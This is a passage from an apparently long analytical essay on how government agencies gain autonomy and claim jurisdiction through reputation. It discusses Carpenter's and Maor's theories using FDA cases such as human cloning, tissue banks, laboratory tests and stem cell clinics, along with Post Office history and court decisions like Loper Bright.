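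The story reached the American public in July 1962, and in October Congress passed a drug law that reformers had struggled to get through. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA explicitly approved it. The agency thus gained the large new task of judging whether drugs work, soon after a conspicuous success at its old task of judging whether they were safe.

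Congress might have passed such a law after a disaster on that scale whatever it thought of the FDA. The agency's reputation more plausibly explains why Congress trusted it with so much discretion. The law called for "adequate and well-controlled" studies and largely left the FDA to decide what that meant.

Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power that a good reputation supports. Directive power lets an agency order a company or researcher to do something or to stop. Gatekeeping power comes from the rule that a product needs approval before anyone may sell it. Few federal agencies have this power, though EPA has it over pesticides. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the methods and vocabulary that other people use. Examples include the phases of clinical trials and terms such as "new drug application", which began as regulators' language and became legal terms.

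Conceptual power probably matters most for an agency's choice of tasks. An agency that has taught an industry what counts as a drug, and what counts as evidence about one, can more easily claim jurisdiction over a new product that might or might not be a drug. The FDA relied on such definitions when it claimed authority over new technologies.

The FDA's reputation also constrains it. In a comment on Carpenter's book, the political scientist Richard Bensel explains that the agency gained autonomy through its reputation, then lost that autonomy because people kept expecting more of it. An agency famous for stopping one dangerous drug will find it hard to explain why it let another through.

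### Who created rural free delivery?

The political scientist Samuel Kernell thinks Carpenter exaggerates the Post Office's independence. In Kernell's account, Congress drove rural free delivery and the department followed, sometimes reluctantly. John Wanamaker, the department-store owner who ran the Post Office from 1889 to 1893, championed free delivery and ran a successful experiment in villages. But after Democrats won the House in 1890, Congress paid little attention to his requests for more money, and he later complained that Congress was the department's real boss.

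In 1893 Congress set aside $10,000 to test mail delivery to farms, but Wanamaker's successor, Wilson Bissell, declined to run the experiment. Bissell said he would need at least $20 million, a figure that was guesswork, according to *Rural delivery*, an account by the letter carriers' union (NALC). Congress kept raising the sum. After it had provided $40,000, the next postmaster general began service in October 1896 on five routes in West Virginia, his home state.

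Kernell also found that the routes went where they would help the majority party. By his estimates, a Republican who had just narrowly taken a seat from a Democrat and was running again got about seventeen routes for the district between 1895 and 1898, compared with one or two for a Democrat who had just taken a seat from a Republican. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress from 1897, so Congress could let a friendly department handle the details. Kernell regards this as delegation, and thinks Carpenter has mistaken it for autonomy.

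Carpenter replied that Kernell had confused the sequence of events. Wanamaker had never specifically asked for $10,000; the House gave him that amount for his first experiment. When the experiment suggested that rural delivery could pay for itself, he asked for $6 million, and Congress refused. Bissell dismissed the program because Congress would not fund it properly. Farmers' petitions came in waves, in response to postal officials. Wanamaker prompted the first wave in 1891, and the numbers rose sharply after officials in 1898 made a petition a condition of getting a route.

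Carpenter argues persuasively that officials organized much of the demand that Congress responded to. But organizing demand for something many members would welcome takes less power than overcoming their opposition. The distribution of routes also looks much like what the Republican leadership would have chosen, and Carpenter himself notes that funding hardly rose between 1908 and 1912 because Republicans already had all the routes they wanted. Kernell accepts that the Post Office became much more professional in the 1890s and that Congress might otherwise have thought the program too risky to give it. Both therefore agree that competence helped the department get the task. Postal savings is better evidence of autonomy because a well-organized industry fought the department over it and lost.

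Some of the dispute comes from Carpenter's definition, which requires an autonomous agency's preferences to differ from those of politicians. Caughey and colleagues object that, under this definition, an agency would lose its autonomy by persuading Congress to adopt its view. They would ask instead whether the agency formed its goals independently and had the means to carry them out. The Post Office could pass that test even though Republicans liked the results, if its officials had arrived at the plan themselves.

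Perlman and Sprick Schuster (2016), in *Delivering the Vote*, found that rural delivery also moved representatives toward rural constituents' views on other subjects, including support for temperance and opposition to immigration. The effects appeared only in counties with newspapers, which suggests that better-informed voters caused them. The finding supports Carpenter's broader point that an agency's work can change politicians' preferences, though it doesn't show that legislators deferred to the Post Office.

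### Do politicians reward good work?

Carpenter's theory implies that politicians give more freedom to agencies that they believe do good work. MacDonald and Franko (2007), in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Bureaucratic Discretion*, asked whether Congress ties policy authority to performance. The tie between performance and budgets looks weak. In the 2000s the White House budget office graded federal programs with a tool called PART. Gilmour and Lewis (2006), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, found that the grades had a statistically significant effect on the office's own recommendations for the 2005 budget, with a larger effect for small and medium-sized programs than for large ones. However, Heinrich (2012) found that the grades had no discernible effect on the funding programs received over time. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, likewise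 concluded that information about results affected some presidential proposals, but that Congress showed little interest in using it.

Carpenter's theory can accommodate this, since an official grade is not a reputation. A program with a mediocre grade may have devoted supporters who will complain to any legislator who tries to cut it. But the findings count against a simpler theory in which an agency earns money and authority just by doing measurably good work. The work also has to impress people whom politicians listen to.

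### Can an agency lose its reputation and gain power?

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, reviewed Carpenter's book in *Drug Kingpin* (2010) for *Issues in Science and Technology*. Carpenter holds that the agency's reputation and power have both declined, and dates the political shift behind the decline from a 1997 law. Miller agrees that its reputation has declined but thinks its power has grown. The FDA can now dictate what a drug's label says, require further trials after approval, and impose restrictions that severely limit sales. If Miller is right, reputation and power moved in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's view that reputation is the main source of the agency's power.

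One possible answer is that these powers increased the FDA's discretion but not its autonomy. Congress granted several of them in 2007, after the Vioxx scandal had damaged the agency's standing. Legislators who have lost confidence in a regulator may still give it more legal authority because they want the problem fixed and no other body is better placed to fix it. This answer preserves the theory but concedes that an agency can acquire tasks through failure as well as success.

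Miller also thinks that Carpenter is too generous about officials' motives. In his experience, they favor policies that bring new responsibilities and bigger budgets. They also know that approving a harmful drug can end a career, while hardly anybody notices when they delay a good one. A regulator uneasy about a new technology therefore tends to delay or block it. Carpenter describes a similar imbalance between the two kinds of error in his work on drug approval, so he and Miller mainly disagree here about how much harm the imbalance does.

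Another example in the review bears on whether the FDA's abilities are unique. Between 1992 and 1994, the agency paid a nonprofit contractor, the Mitre Corporation, to review five supplements to earlier applications. Mitre reached the same recommendation as FDA staff every time, in two to four months and for $20,000 to $70,000. These results suggest that some of the expertise behind the FDA's reputation may be available elsewhere. But five supplements are too few to show that a contractor could replace the agency's reviewers, and the test did not cover the final decision, for which the public would blame the FDA.

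### The democratic objection

People who accept Carpenter's explanation of bureaucratic autonomy may still dislike that autonomy. Public administration scholars Anthony Bertelli and Madalina Busuioc warned in 2021 that authority drawn from reputation can escape democratic control. Elected politicians are supposed to direct agencies, but doing so can be too politically damaging when an agency has enough admirers.

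The Post Office shows how this can go wrong. Its officials were the main force behind an anti-pornography law of 1873, and under Anthony Comstock they became the most feared moral police the country had known. Comstock repeatedly got Congress to extend his authority, with help from the Anti-Saloon League, societies for the suppression of vice, and opponents of abortion in the American Medical Association.

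Carpenter treats broad support as a kind of legitimacy, because an agency cannot win such support by serving a single party or class. Congress also keeps its legal powers, as the Reclamation Service discovered. But organized groups are not the electorate, and Caughey and colleagues note that agencies often escape politicians' control but are then captured by other interests. This objection is most serious where an agency's supporters are well organized and the people it harms, like many of Comstock's targets, are not.

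### When a President tightens control

Carpenter's historical argument is mostly about Congress. Presidents appear in it as allies or as people a strong agency could refuse. After 1905, Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn Comstock's enforcement against their political opponents, and postal officials refused to cooperate. Carpenter left the military and the State Department out of his study partly because the Constitution gives the President more authority over foreign policy, which makes autonomy there "an altogether different matter". If Presidents come to direct domestic agencies as closely as they direct diplomats, the theory will apply to less of the government.

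Donald Trump moved in that direction in 2025, when he ordered independent regulatory commissions to submit their significant rules to the White House for review and revived a plan to make career officials in policy jobs easier to fire. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose research Caughey and colleagues summarize, argues that American politicians control agencies less than their counterparts in parliamentary systems do because different bodies hold the powers to appoint officials, remove them and pass laws. His argument suggests that gathering more of these powers in the White House should strengthen political control of agencies.

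Making officials easier to dismiss would weaken agency autonomy, which depends on coalitions that take years to build. Wiley's campaign outlasted several Presidents. Officials who expect to lose their jobs when they displease the White House have less time to build such a coalition, and less reason to try.

The FDA's famous reputation has not kept political appointees out of its decisions. Miller alleges that the agency approved a dubious female condom after the health secretary said that delay was unacceptable, and that its officials looked hard for reasons to reject a hormone for dairy cows because Vice President Al Gore disapproved of it. Carpenter criticizes a later commissioner for overruling a decision to let pharmacies sell the Plan B contraceptive without a prescription. But these decisions concerned single products and did not change the agency's jurisdiction.

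EPA's withdrawal from greenhouse gas regulation in 2026 went much further, because the agency gave up a whole task after a presidential order. EPA's standing among climate scientists and environmental groups did not prevent the withdrawal. Carpenter could answer that these supporters came largely from one side of politics, so EPA lacked the mixed coalition that his theory requires. That is plausible, but few agencies can assemble such a coalition in a country as polarized as the United States, so the theory would predict little autonomy for most of them.

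In the early nineteenth century, the Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers gained some independence because politicians relied on it for information about western territories that few of them had seen. Caughey and colleagues report that the Corps lost this independence once political conditions changed.

Presidential control is also limited by the agency's ability to do what the President wants. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) studies control and capacity together, including Presidents' control over agencies' rulemaking agendas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues that laws become "merely expressions of intent" when agencies cannot administer the programs Congress creates. The same is true of presidential orders, because ordering an agency to take on a problem does not give it the ability to do so.

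Tight control makes an agency's own motives harder to identify, as EPA's retreat did. The best evidence that an agency's own officials wanted a task is that the agency claimed it before the White House asked, or kept claiming it under Presidents with opposite views.

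## Claiming authority over a new technology: Maor's model and the FDA cases

Maor's 2010 article is about jurisdictional claims, a narrower subject than the campaigns Carpenter describes. Because a claim needs no new law, officials have considerable choice about when to make one. Maor explains the timing of claims with what he calls a verbal model, one stated in words rather than equations.

### The model and its two triggers

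The model assumes that regulators care about their reputations, especially for doing something no other body does as well. In his later survey, Maor quotes Carpenter's view that for many agencies protecting their reputation is "the simplest and most powerful dynamic governing their behavior". Officials also have workloads and lawsuits to worry about, which gives them reasons to leave a new technology alone. Claiming jurisdiction commits the agency to supervising something it may not yet understand and makes it answerable for what happens next. One would therefore expect an agency to make no claim until staying silent would harm it.

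Maor identifies two developments that tend to put an agency's reputation at stake and so prompt it to claim authority. One is new information about how serious the harm from the technology could be. Inaction that looked patient when the technique was obscure looks negligent once the danger is known. The FDA has particular reason to worry about looking negligent, given the complaints of weak enforcement that Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan recorded.

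The other development involves a rival regulator. If the rival tries to formalize its own authority, the agency could lose a field that people associate with it. If the rival instead neglects an official duty to act, people may start asking why nobody else has stepped in.

A public claim of jurisdiction quickly shows worried audiences that somebody is in charge and warns the rival. It can also change behavior before the agency enforces anything. Javitt and Hudson, in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*, observe that the FDA's statements about human cloning deterred people from attempting it, at least publicly.

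Maor gives no formula, but a simple one helps to show what the argument depends on. Let *h* be the chance that the technology visibly harms people. Let *B* be the blame the agency would then get for having ignored it, and *F* the blame it would get for having taken charge and failed. Let *R* be the standing it would lose to a rival by keeping quiet, and *C* the cost of the claim in work and legal risk. The agency gains from making the claim when

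*h*(*B* − *F*) + *R* > *C*.

A rival's move raises *R*. Alarming news raises *h*, but this favors a claim only if *B*, the blame for ignoring the danger, is larger than *F*, the blame for taking charge and failing. That is usually true for the FDA, because it can refuse permission until it knows more, and a product that never reaches patients cannot fail while the agency is responsible for it. An agency without this power, or without the skill to use it, may be better off staying out, so competence matters even when a threat prompts the claim.

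The rival trigger is also broad. A rival can prompt a claim by acting or by failing to act, so a researcher could find a trigger in almost anything another agency did or didn't do. The only real limit is that inaction counts only if the rival had an official duty to act.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats patients by changing the genetic material in their cells. The FDA's likely rival in this case was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research and part of the same department. NIH had set up an expert committee on recombinant DNA in 1974. By the early 1980s, laboratory work with such DNA had proved generally safe, and the committee had little left to do. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of the committee's reviews, a report called "Splicing Life" suggested a new mission for it, reviewing proposals to transfer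 DNA into people. In 1983 a working group recommended that the committee oversee the first trials, and the plan appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in January 1984.

In December 1984 the FDA stated, in a proposed policy on biotechnology, that genetic material for human gene therapy would have to meet the same requirements as other biological drugs. This fits Maor's rival trigger well, since the claim followed NIH's plan within a year. But the FDA published the statement as part of a White House effort to set out which existing laws applied to biotechnology, so it would probably have claimed this authority even if it had not felt threatened.

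The FDA's better-known statement on the subject is its October 1993 notice, *Application of Current Statutory Authorities to Human Somatic Cell Therapy Products*. In it, the agency asserted that its existing laws, though older than gene therapy, were "sufficiently broad" to cover it. Companies that grew, activated or genetically modified cells outside the body would need a license, but doctors who transplanted bone marrow with minimal processing would not, a distinction that later became important in court. The FDA said it was responding to manufacturers' requests for clarity.

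That reason is believable because the industry was not surprised. James Barrett, chairman of the company Genetic Therapy, said in BioCentury's *The FDA's word on cell and gene therapies* (1993) that he saw nothing particularly new in the notice and that the FDA had always regulated the field. The rival trigger also fits less well if the claim dates to 1993, because the NIH committee had reviewed its first trial in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. Whether the case supports the model therefore depends partly on the date chosen.

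The FDA's claim to authority has lasted. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed to decide together which trials the committee should review. A patient's death in 1999 brought closer scrutiny for a time, but in 2016 NIH restricted the committee's reviews to a small class of trials, while the FDA kept its power to approve or stop any trial.

### Human tissue transplants

In December 1993 the FDA issued a rule, effective immediately, that required tissue banks to test and screen donors of tissues such as bone and skin for infectious diseases. Two years earlier, investigators had traced several HIV infections to a single donor. The FDA had since learned that dealers were offering imported tissue from donors who had not been properly tested.

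This is the clearest example of new information about harm, though the two years between the HIV cases and the rule need explaining. Members of Congress were also pressing for regulation in 1993, and the FDA may have acted to satisfy them or to keep them from writing a stricter law. Claiming jurisdiction took the agency relatively little work because it relied on its power to stop the spread of communicable disease. That power let it require screening without approving each piece of bone as if it were a new drug.

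The rule did not cover sperm and eggs. In testimony recorded in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2003), the law professor Richard Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, called this a conscious but unexplained decision. Seven or eight years later, the agency concluded that it could no longer justify the exception, since sperm and egg banks posed the same risks of transmitting disease as other tissue banks. If the risks were the same all along, the seriousness of the harm cannot explain why the FDA claimed authority over one kind of tissue first. Merrill suggested that the agency may have been deferring to the states, because California and New York were already doing a good deal.

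The FDA extended its authority over tissue in stages. In 1997 it proposed a tiered system under which it would supervise cells and tissues more strictly the more a company altered them. It published a rule setting out the criteria in January 2001, according to its web page *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*. The rule covered reproductive cells.

### Complex laboratory tests

Hospitals and commercial laboratories have long designed diagnostic tests for use in their own facilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs, oversees these laboratories under a 1988 law. In 1997 the FDA announced that a laboratory developing its own test was making a medical device and so fell under its jurisdiction, but it mostly left laboratories alone.

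In September 2006 the agency went further and published draft guidance on tests that use a formula to combine several measurements into a single score, such as the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Doctors cannot easily check such a score, and some patients were using one to decide whether to have chemotherapy, which could count as new information about serious harm. CMS, a rival agency, had failed to act, since it dropped its plan for special standards for genetic testing laboratories that same year. It is debatable whether CMS had an official duty to write those standards, as Maor's trigger requires, because the 1988 law did not specifically call for them.

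Commercial interests are another possible explanation. Companies that sold test kits to hospitals needed the FDA's permission, while a laboratory could offer a competing test without it. The companies had good reason to complain, and the FDA had reason to worry that firms would avoid its review by calling themselves laboratories. Unlike with tissue banking, the agency had already asserted authority over this field nine years earlier, so the 2006 guidance looks more like a decision to start using an old claim than a new claim.

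### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in early 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning that March, and in June the National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended that Congress ban it. In one television poll, 87% of respondents wanted a ban. Yet the FDA was willing to defer to the commission on the ethical issues until January 1998, according to Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld.

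That month Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, drew national attention with a plan to clone a human being using private money. On January 11 Donna Shalala, the health secretary, called Seed a "mad scientist" who had to be stopped. The next day Michael Friedman, the FDA's acting commissioner, appeared on a radio talk show and asserted that the agency had jurisdiction. He added that anyone who tried to clone a person without the FDA's permission would be breaking the law.

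Philip Noguchi, who directed the agency's work on cell and gene therapies, later called Seed's announcement "the signal" that nobody could remain neutral about human cloning. This is unusually direct evidence of why the agency acted, although it was given after the event. It supports the idea of a claim under threat more clearly than it supports either of Maor's triggers. The announcement made the danger of cloning seem closer without revealing anything about how serious it was, so it counts as new information about seriousness only on a generous reading. No rival regulator was involved either, because the bioethics commission could only give advice.

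Political pressure explains the timing at least as well as concern for reputation does. The day before Friedman spoke, Shalala, who headed the department to which the FDA belongs, had promised on national television to stop Seed. An acting commissioner with no concern for the agency's reputation might still have looked for a way to keep that promise.

The biotechnology industry also wanted the FDA to act. Price (1998), in *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?*, describes a letter from the industry's main association to Shalala, copied to Friedman, which argued that the FDA already had the power it needed. She suspects companies feared that Congress would otherwise pass a ban so broad that it would also stop useful research on replacement organs and skin. Javitt and Hudson trace the FDA's first claim of authority to the radio program on January 12, so the letter, dated January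 13, did not prompt it, although Price places the FDA's announcement several days after the letter. The industry's support must still have made the claim easier to repeat.

The FDA repeated its claim of authority over cloning in a letter to Senator Edward Kennedy in February 1998, in another to research ethics boards that October, and in its *Letter to Associations* (2001). Its officials were careful to tell Kennedy that this authority covered only whether experiments were safe enough to proceed, not whether to prohibit cloning altogether. Kathryn Zoon, who led the FDA's center for biological products, told Congress that she would not withhold approval from a project that raised no questions of safety or effectiveness.

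James Benson, a former acting commissioner of the FDA, told the President's Council on Bioethics that no agency had more experience in weighing risks against benefits, but that the FDA should not be responsible for moral decisions. This is probably one reason for the agency's caution. Both versions of the reputational theory therefore seem to explain part of the case. A sense of threat may explain why the FDA spoke in January 1998, while the agency's strengths explain why it spoke about safety and treated a moral controversy as a question about an experimental drug.

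### The legal footing of the cloning claim

The FDA never published a full legal argument for its authority over cloning. Its power mostly covers products, not activities, so it had to identify a product to regulate. The relevant law defines a drug as something intended to treat disease or affect the structure or function of the body. Merrill pointed out that it was unclear whose body this would be. The "drug" might be an embryo that endangers the woman carrying it, or genetic material that endangers the future child, and the agency had not chosen between them.

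Merrill considered the claim "something of a stretch" but possibly legitimate. Price examined the three categories the FDA could have used (drugs, devices and biological products) and concluded that none supported it. Under her later name, Elizabeth Foley, she called the claim "undefendable" in California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*. Zoon replied in the same article that the FDA was "very confident" of its jurisdiction.

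Javitt and Hudson supplied the argument the FDA had left out. Gene therapy adds genetic material to a cell, and cloning replaces nearly all of it, so the agency could treat cloning as an extreme form of gene therapy. The difficulty is that the patient does not exist yet. They answered that Congress passed the 1962 drug law because thalidomide had injured children in the womb, so it must have meant to protect people not yet born. This makes the claim much more plausible, but a judge could accept that the law protects a future child from a drug and still doubt that the child's own genes are a drug.

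The informality also had drawbacks. Merrill thought the FDA would have been wiser to publish its reasoning and invite comments, because a court would have given the result more weight and critics might have found problems the agency had missed. In a shorter 2004 article for the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), Javitt and Hudson warned that the lack of a stated legal basis could weaken any attempt at enforcement.

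The FDA still asserts authority over human cloning on its website. The claim has survived mainly because nobody with a serious prospect of cloning a person has challenged it in court. An agency's claim can last for decades on weak legal grounds when almost everyone opposes the activity and no company makes money from it.

### Loper Bright and the laboratory tests

When Merrill spoke in 2003, an agency defending such a claim could still hope for Chevron deference to its reading of an unclear statute. Merrill saw two obstacles for the FDA. It was uncertain whether deference applied when an agency interpreted the limits of its own jurisdiction, and a later case, *Mead*, had mostly reserved deference for interpretations reached through formal procedures, so one given in a radio interview would not qualify.

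The Supreme Court settled in 2013 that Chevron deference also covered an agency's interpretation of its own jurisdiction. In June 2024 it abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency formed it around the time Congress passed the law and has held it consistently since. An agency claiming a new technology under an old statute can rarely show either. Earlier decisions that relied on Chevron remain in force, and Congress can still explicitly leave a question to an agency.

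*Loper Bright* was one of several setbacks for agencies. Emerson (2025), in *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State*, groups together challenges to agencies' power to interpret the law, make policy, judge cases and keep the President from removing their officials. He argues that if all of these succeeded, agencies would no longer have independent powers that bind anyone.

The FDA's claim to authority over laboratory tests was one of the first to fail after *Loper Bright*. The agency had never finalized its 2006 guidance. In 2014 it proposed a broader scheme, then shelved it after the 2016 election, and in 2020 the health department announced that the FDA could not require approval of these tests without a formal rule. In May 2024, after Congress had failed to pass a bill on the subject, the FDA issued such a rule, which would phase out its general leniency toward laboratories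 over four years. Laboratory associations sued. On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas cited *Loper Bright* and struck the rule down, ruling that the tests were professional services, not manufactured devices. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations.

The agency had prepared this claim much more carefully than the one over cloning, publishing a proposal, answering comments and explaining its reading of the statute. But the rule would have imposed large costs on laboratories across the country, and they had the money and the motive to fight it. The FDA had asserted this authority since 1997, and trying to enforce it left the agency with less authority than before.

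### Stem cell clinics

The 1993 line between processed cells and ordinary transplants has held up better. Some clinics take stem cells from a patient's bone marrow or fat, process them and inject them back into the patient. These clinics regard this as medical practice, which the states oversee. Lewis (2020), in *Innovating Federalism in the Life Sciences*, similarly disputes that the FDA has exclusive jurisdiction over such new therapies. In her view, federal authority covers the drugs and biological products used in the therapies, and state authority covers the procedures.

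In August 2010 the FDA asked a court to stop Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company that grew patients' stem cells in culture before reinjecting them. Cyranoski's *FDA challenges stem-cell clinic* called the case a landmark test of the agency's jurisdiction. The judge ruled for the FDA in July 2012, agreeing that the company had more than minimally manipulated the cells. RAPS's *Former FDA Official Slams Regulation of Stem Cells* explains that the decision put the treatment under the FDA instead of Colorado's medical board. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2014.

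The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a doctor who grows a patient's own cells for that same patient has little in common with a drug company. It adds that the Supreme Court has often rejected FDA definitions that greatly extended the agency's reach, most famously over tobacco. In 2022, a federal judge in California similarly ruled that the FDA could not stop two clinics from injecting patients with cells from their own fat. In Pink Sheet's *FDA Court Loss Shows 'Disconnect' Between Old Regulatory Language And Cell Therapy Technology*, a former FDA official called statutes' failure to keep up with science an "existential crisis".

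But an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024, three months after *Loper Bright*. Some claims over new technologies can evidently survive the end of deference. The change favors those that fit the words of the statute reasonably well, as a processed cell injected to treat disease fits the definition of a drug.

The Supreme Court has raised *C* in the inequality above for any claim that somebody will want to contest. If Maor is right that agencies weigh reputational threats against *C*, they should now need a stronger threat before they make such a claim. They may also prefer to make claims in forms that are hard to challenge, such as a speech, a letter or guidance that never becomes binding.

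### Cases in which no claim followed

In all of Maor's cases, the FDA eventually claimed authority. This makes it hard to test a model of when claims are most likely, because a researcher also needs to know how often the same threats arose and the agency did nothing. Most new medical techniques produce some alarming news, and many interest more than one agency, so a researcher who starts from a claim and looks backward will usually find a threat.

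Suppose, for illustration, that twenty new technologies appeared, sixteen of them raised a threat of the kind Maor describes, and the FDA claimed four. If it had picked those four at random, there would be about a 38% chance that all of them had raised a threat. If only five of the twenty had raised a threat, that chance would fall to about 0.1%, and the same four cases would be strong evidence for the model. To know which situation is closer to the truth, one would have to count the technologies that the FDA left alone.

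The cases are also not independent. In a letter to researchers, the Department of Health and Human Services said that the 1993 gene therapy notice and the 1997 tissue plan had already given notice of the FDA's authority over cell products. Zoon cited the agency's past statements on the same subjects when she defended its position on cloning. Each claim made the next one easier to make, so an agency might keep extending its authority only because it had done so before.

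Maor can fairly reply that he traced how each claim developed and did not just note that a threat had come first. The FDA did nothing public about cloning for most of 1997, then acted within days of Seed's publicity. This comparison within a single case makes it more believable that outside pressure prompted the claim, but we still can't tell whether equal pressure would have prompted the FDA to claim authority over something else.

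Fertility medicine shows that new information about harm might not lead an agency to claim authority. In 2001 the FDA stepped in to stop clinics from transferring material from a donor's egg into another woman's egg without the agency's permission. It had not intervened over ICSI, a technique in which doctors inject a single sperm into an egg. Francis Fukuyama, a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, asked Merrill whether this difference was arbitrary, since even some practitioners of ICSI had questioned its safety. Such doubts look a lot like the new information about harm in Maor's model, but the FDA did not respond by claiming authority over ICSI.

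Merrill would not comment on that case, but he gave the council a general reason why the FDA had mostly left fertility treatments alone. If it declared them to be drugs, every clinic offering them would immediately be breaking the law, because none had FDA approval. The agency had faced the same problem about twenty-five years earlier, when people asked why it did not regulate all intrauterine contraceptives as drugs. Doing so would have made every such device on the market illegal when many women were already using them. Under the drug law, the agency could either regulate more than it wanted to or not regulate at all. Cloning did not pose this problem, because nobody was yet cloning people and the FDA could claim authority over it without putting anyone out of business.

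This explanation doesn't depend on reputation, although it is compatible with a reputational account, since closing fertility clinics would have enraged patients. If it is right, the FDA claims technologies early or not at all, because a claim meets more resistance as people come to depend on the technology. The laboratory tests support this. The agency had left most of them alone for decades, and by the time it seriously tried to regulate them, there was a large industry to resist it.

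A fairer test would begin with a list of technologies that the FDA could plausibly have claimed, chosen without regard to whether it did. The list would include ICSI, genetic screening of embryos, and sperm banks during the years when the agency exempted them. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would then record when alarming news about each technology appeared, when a rival moved to claim it, how many people already used it, and how well the statute covered it. If Maor is right, the FDA's claims should follow soon after threats such as alarming news or a rival's move, and seldom come without them, even among technologies with similar numbers of users and similar coverage under the statute.

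The comparison should also include weaker agencies. The FDA was already the country's best-known judge of medical risk when it made all four claims, so a theory that agencies claim tasks when they are already strong could also have predicted them.

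## Declining a task, staying silent and hedging

Agencies that want to stay out of a problem mostly do so in one of four ways. Some say that the law does not let them act. This denial is public and usually comes with a legal argument that a court or a later administrator can examine. Others neglect a task that is undisputedly theirs, and the evidence is in budgets, staff numbers and missed inspections. An agency can also say nothing, which leaves very little evidence because outsiders can't easily tell a decision to keep quiet from a failure to notice the problem. Or it can claim the task in terms so vague that no one could show it had failed. It announces that it takes a risk seriously and will act as appropriate, but names no product, deadline or standard.

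An agency's claim is too vague to fail if no later event could show that the agency had broken its word. The FDA's claim over human cloning was not this vague, because the birth of a cloned baby would have shown that the agency had failed.

Agencies can combine these forms. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, neglected its railroad plan while asking Congress to take the job away.

### Deliberate ambiguity

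Vague language can also help an agency that wants a task. *Robust Action and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity in a Bureaucratic Cohort* (Carpenter, Moore and colleagues, 2007) examines the FDA scientists behind the 1963 investigational new drug regulations, which govern the testing of unapproved drugs on people. The term "robust action" comes from the sociologists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell, who used it in 1993 to describe how Cosimo de' Medici ruled Florence. He made moves that each of his allies could interpret differently and that committed him to very little. Similarly, an official who writes an ambiguous rule can keep the support of people who disagree and settle what the rule means later.

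The 1963 regulations required companies to send the FDA their plans before testing drugs on people, and divided the tests into three phases. They described the second phase as trials on a limited number of patients, but didn't specify the number. Companies could take this as room for their own judgment, while FDA reviewers could still ask for more evidence. If the regulations had set a number, companies could have held the agency to it, and a drug that met the requirement and then hurt people would have embarrassed the FDA.

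This ambiguity gave the FDA more power in work it wanted to do. An agency that doubts its own competence can also use ambiguity to avoid raising expectations it can't meet. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, seems to use it in both ways. Abolafia and Hatmaker, whose research Maor summarizes, found that the Fed made its signals clearer or more opaque as political and economic circumstances changed, partly to influence people's immediate behavior and partly to protect its longer-term reputation.

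An agency's later actions help distinguish the two uses of vague language. The FDA gave its vague phrases a meaning by deciding thousands of applications. An agency that is merely hedging has no reason to do this, so its terms stay vague. Vagueness by itself is poor evidence of strategy, since officials also write vaguely when they disagree or don't yet understand the problem. Drafts showing that someone had removed a deadline or a standard would be much better evidence.

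### Comparing the costs of claiming and declining

A simple comparison shows how one agency might claim a task because it is good at it, and another because it is afraid. The comparison is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let *p* be the chance that the agency succeeds at the task, and *V* the visible credit it gets if it does. As in the inequality for Maor's model, *F* is the blame it gets for taking charge and failing, *h* is the chance of visible harm, and *B* is the blame it gets for having stood by. The agency claims the task when

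*pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*hB*.

Suppose that *V* is 10, *F* is 20, *B* is 10 and *h* is 0.3. Staying out has an expected value of −3 for any agency. A strong agency with an 80% chance of success can expect 8 − 4 = 4 from claiming the task, so it does. This is called claiming from strength, because the agency would claim the task even if nobody ever blamed bystanders and staying out were worth zero.

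A weak agency with a 30% chance of success can expect 3 − 14 = −11 from claiming the task, so it stays out. Suppose a scandal then makes the public much angrier at agencies that stood by, and *B* rises from 10 to 50. Staying out is now worth −15, which is worse than −11, so the agency claims under threat, even though it is no more competent and its chance of success is still 30%.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest chance of success at which a claim is worthwhile:

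*p* > (*F* − *hB*) / (*V* + *F*).

With these numbers, the scandal lowers that minimum from about 57% to about 17%. If *hB* exceeded *F*, even an agency certain to fail would claim the task.

The two versions of the reputational theory are therefore compatible. Agencies differ mainly in *p*, so a researcher who compares several agencies under similar pressure, as Carpenter did with his three departments, should see the capable ones seeking work. Within a single agency, competence changes slowly but public anger can change in a week, so a researcher who follows one agency over time, as Maor did with the FDA, should mostly see it respond to threats.

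Hedging is harder to fit into this account. Suppose a vague claim would bring the weak agency only 3 in credit for success and 5 in blame for failure. Its expected value is 0.9 − 3.5 = −2.6, which is slightly better than staying out before the scandal and far better than either alternative after it. On these figures, weak agencies would always hedge. The likely reason they don't is that a vague claim may not protect them after a disaster. A congressional committee can quote the agency's own statement that the problem was its concern, and blame it as if it had claimed the task outright.

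The comparison leaves out legal costs and presidential orders, either of which can outweigh all the factors it includes. It is also very easy to explain a decision afterward by assuming a suitable value for *B*. To use the comparison fairly, one would have to estimate public anger from polls, hearings or editorials from before the agency's decision.

### When regulators answer their critics

Silence is hard to study because it produces no documents, but researchers can count the times an agency could have responded to something and did not. Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, did this for Israel's banking regulator, an autonomous unit within the central bank. They collected opinions expressed publicly about the regulator between 1998 and mid-2009, treated each as a separate chance to reply, and found that the regulator did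 not reply to most of them.

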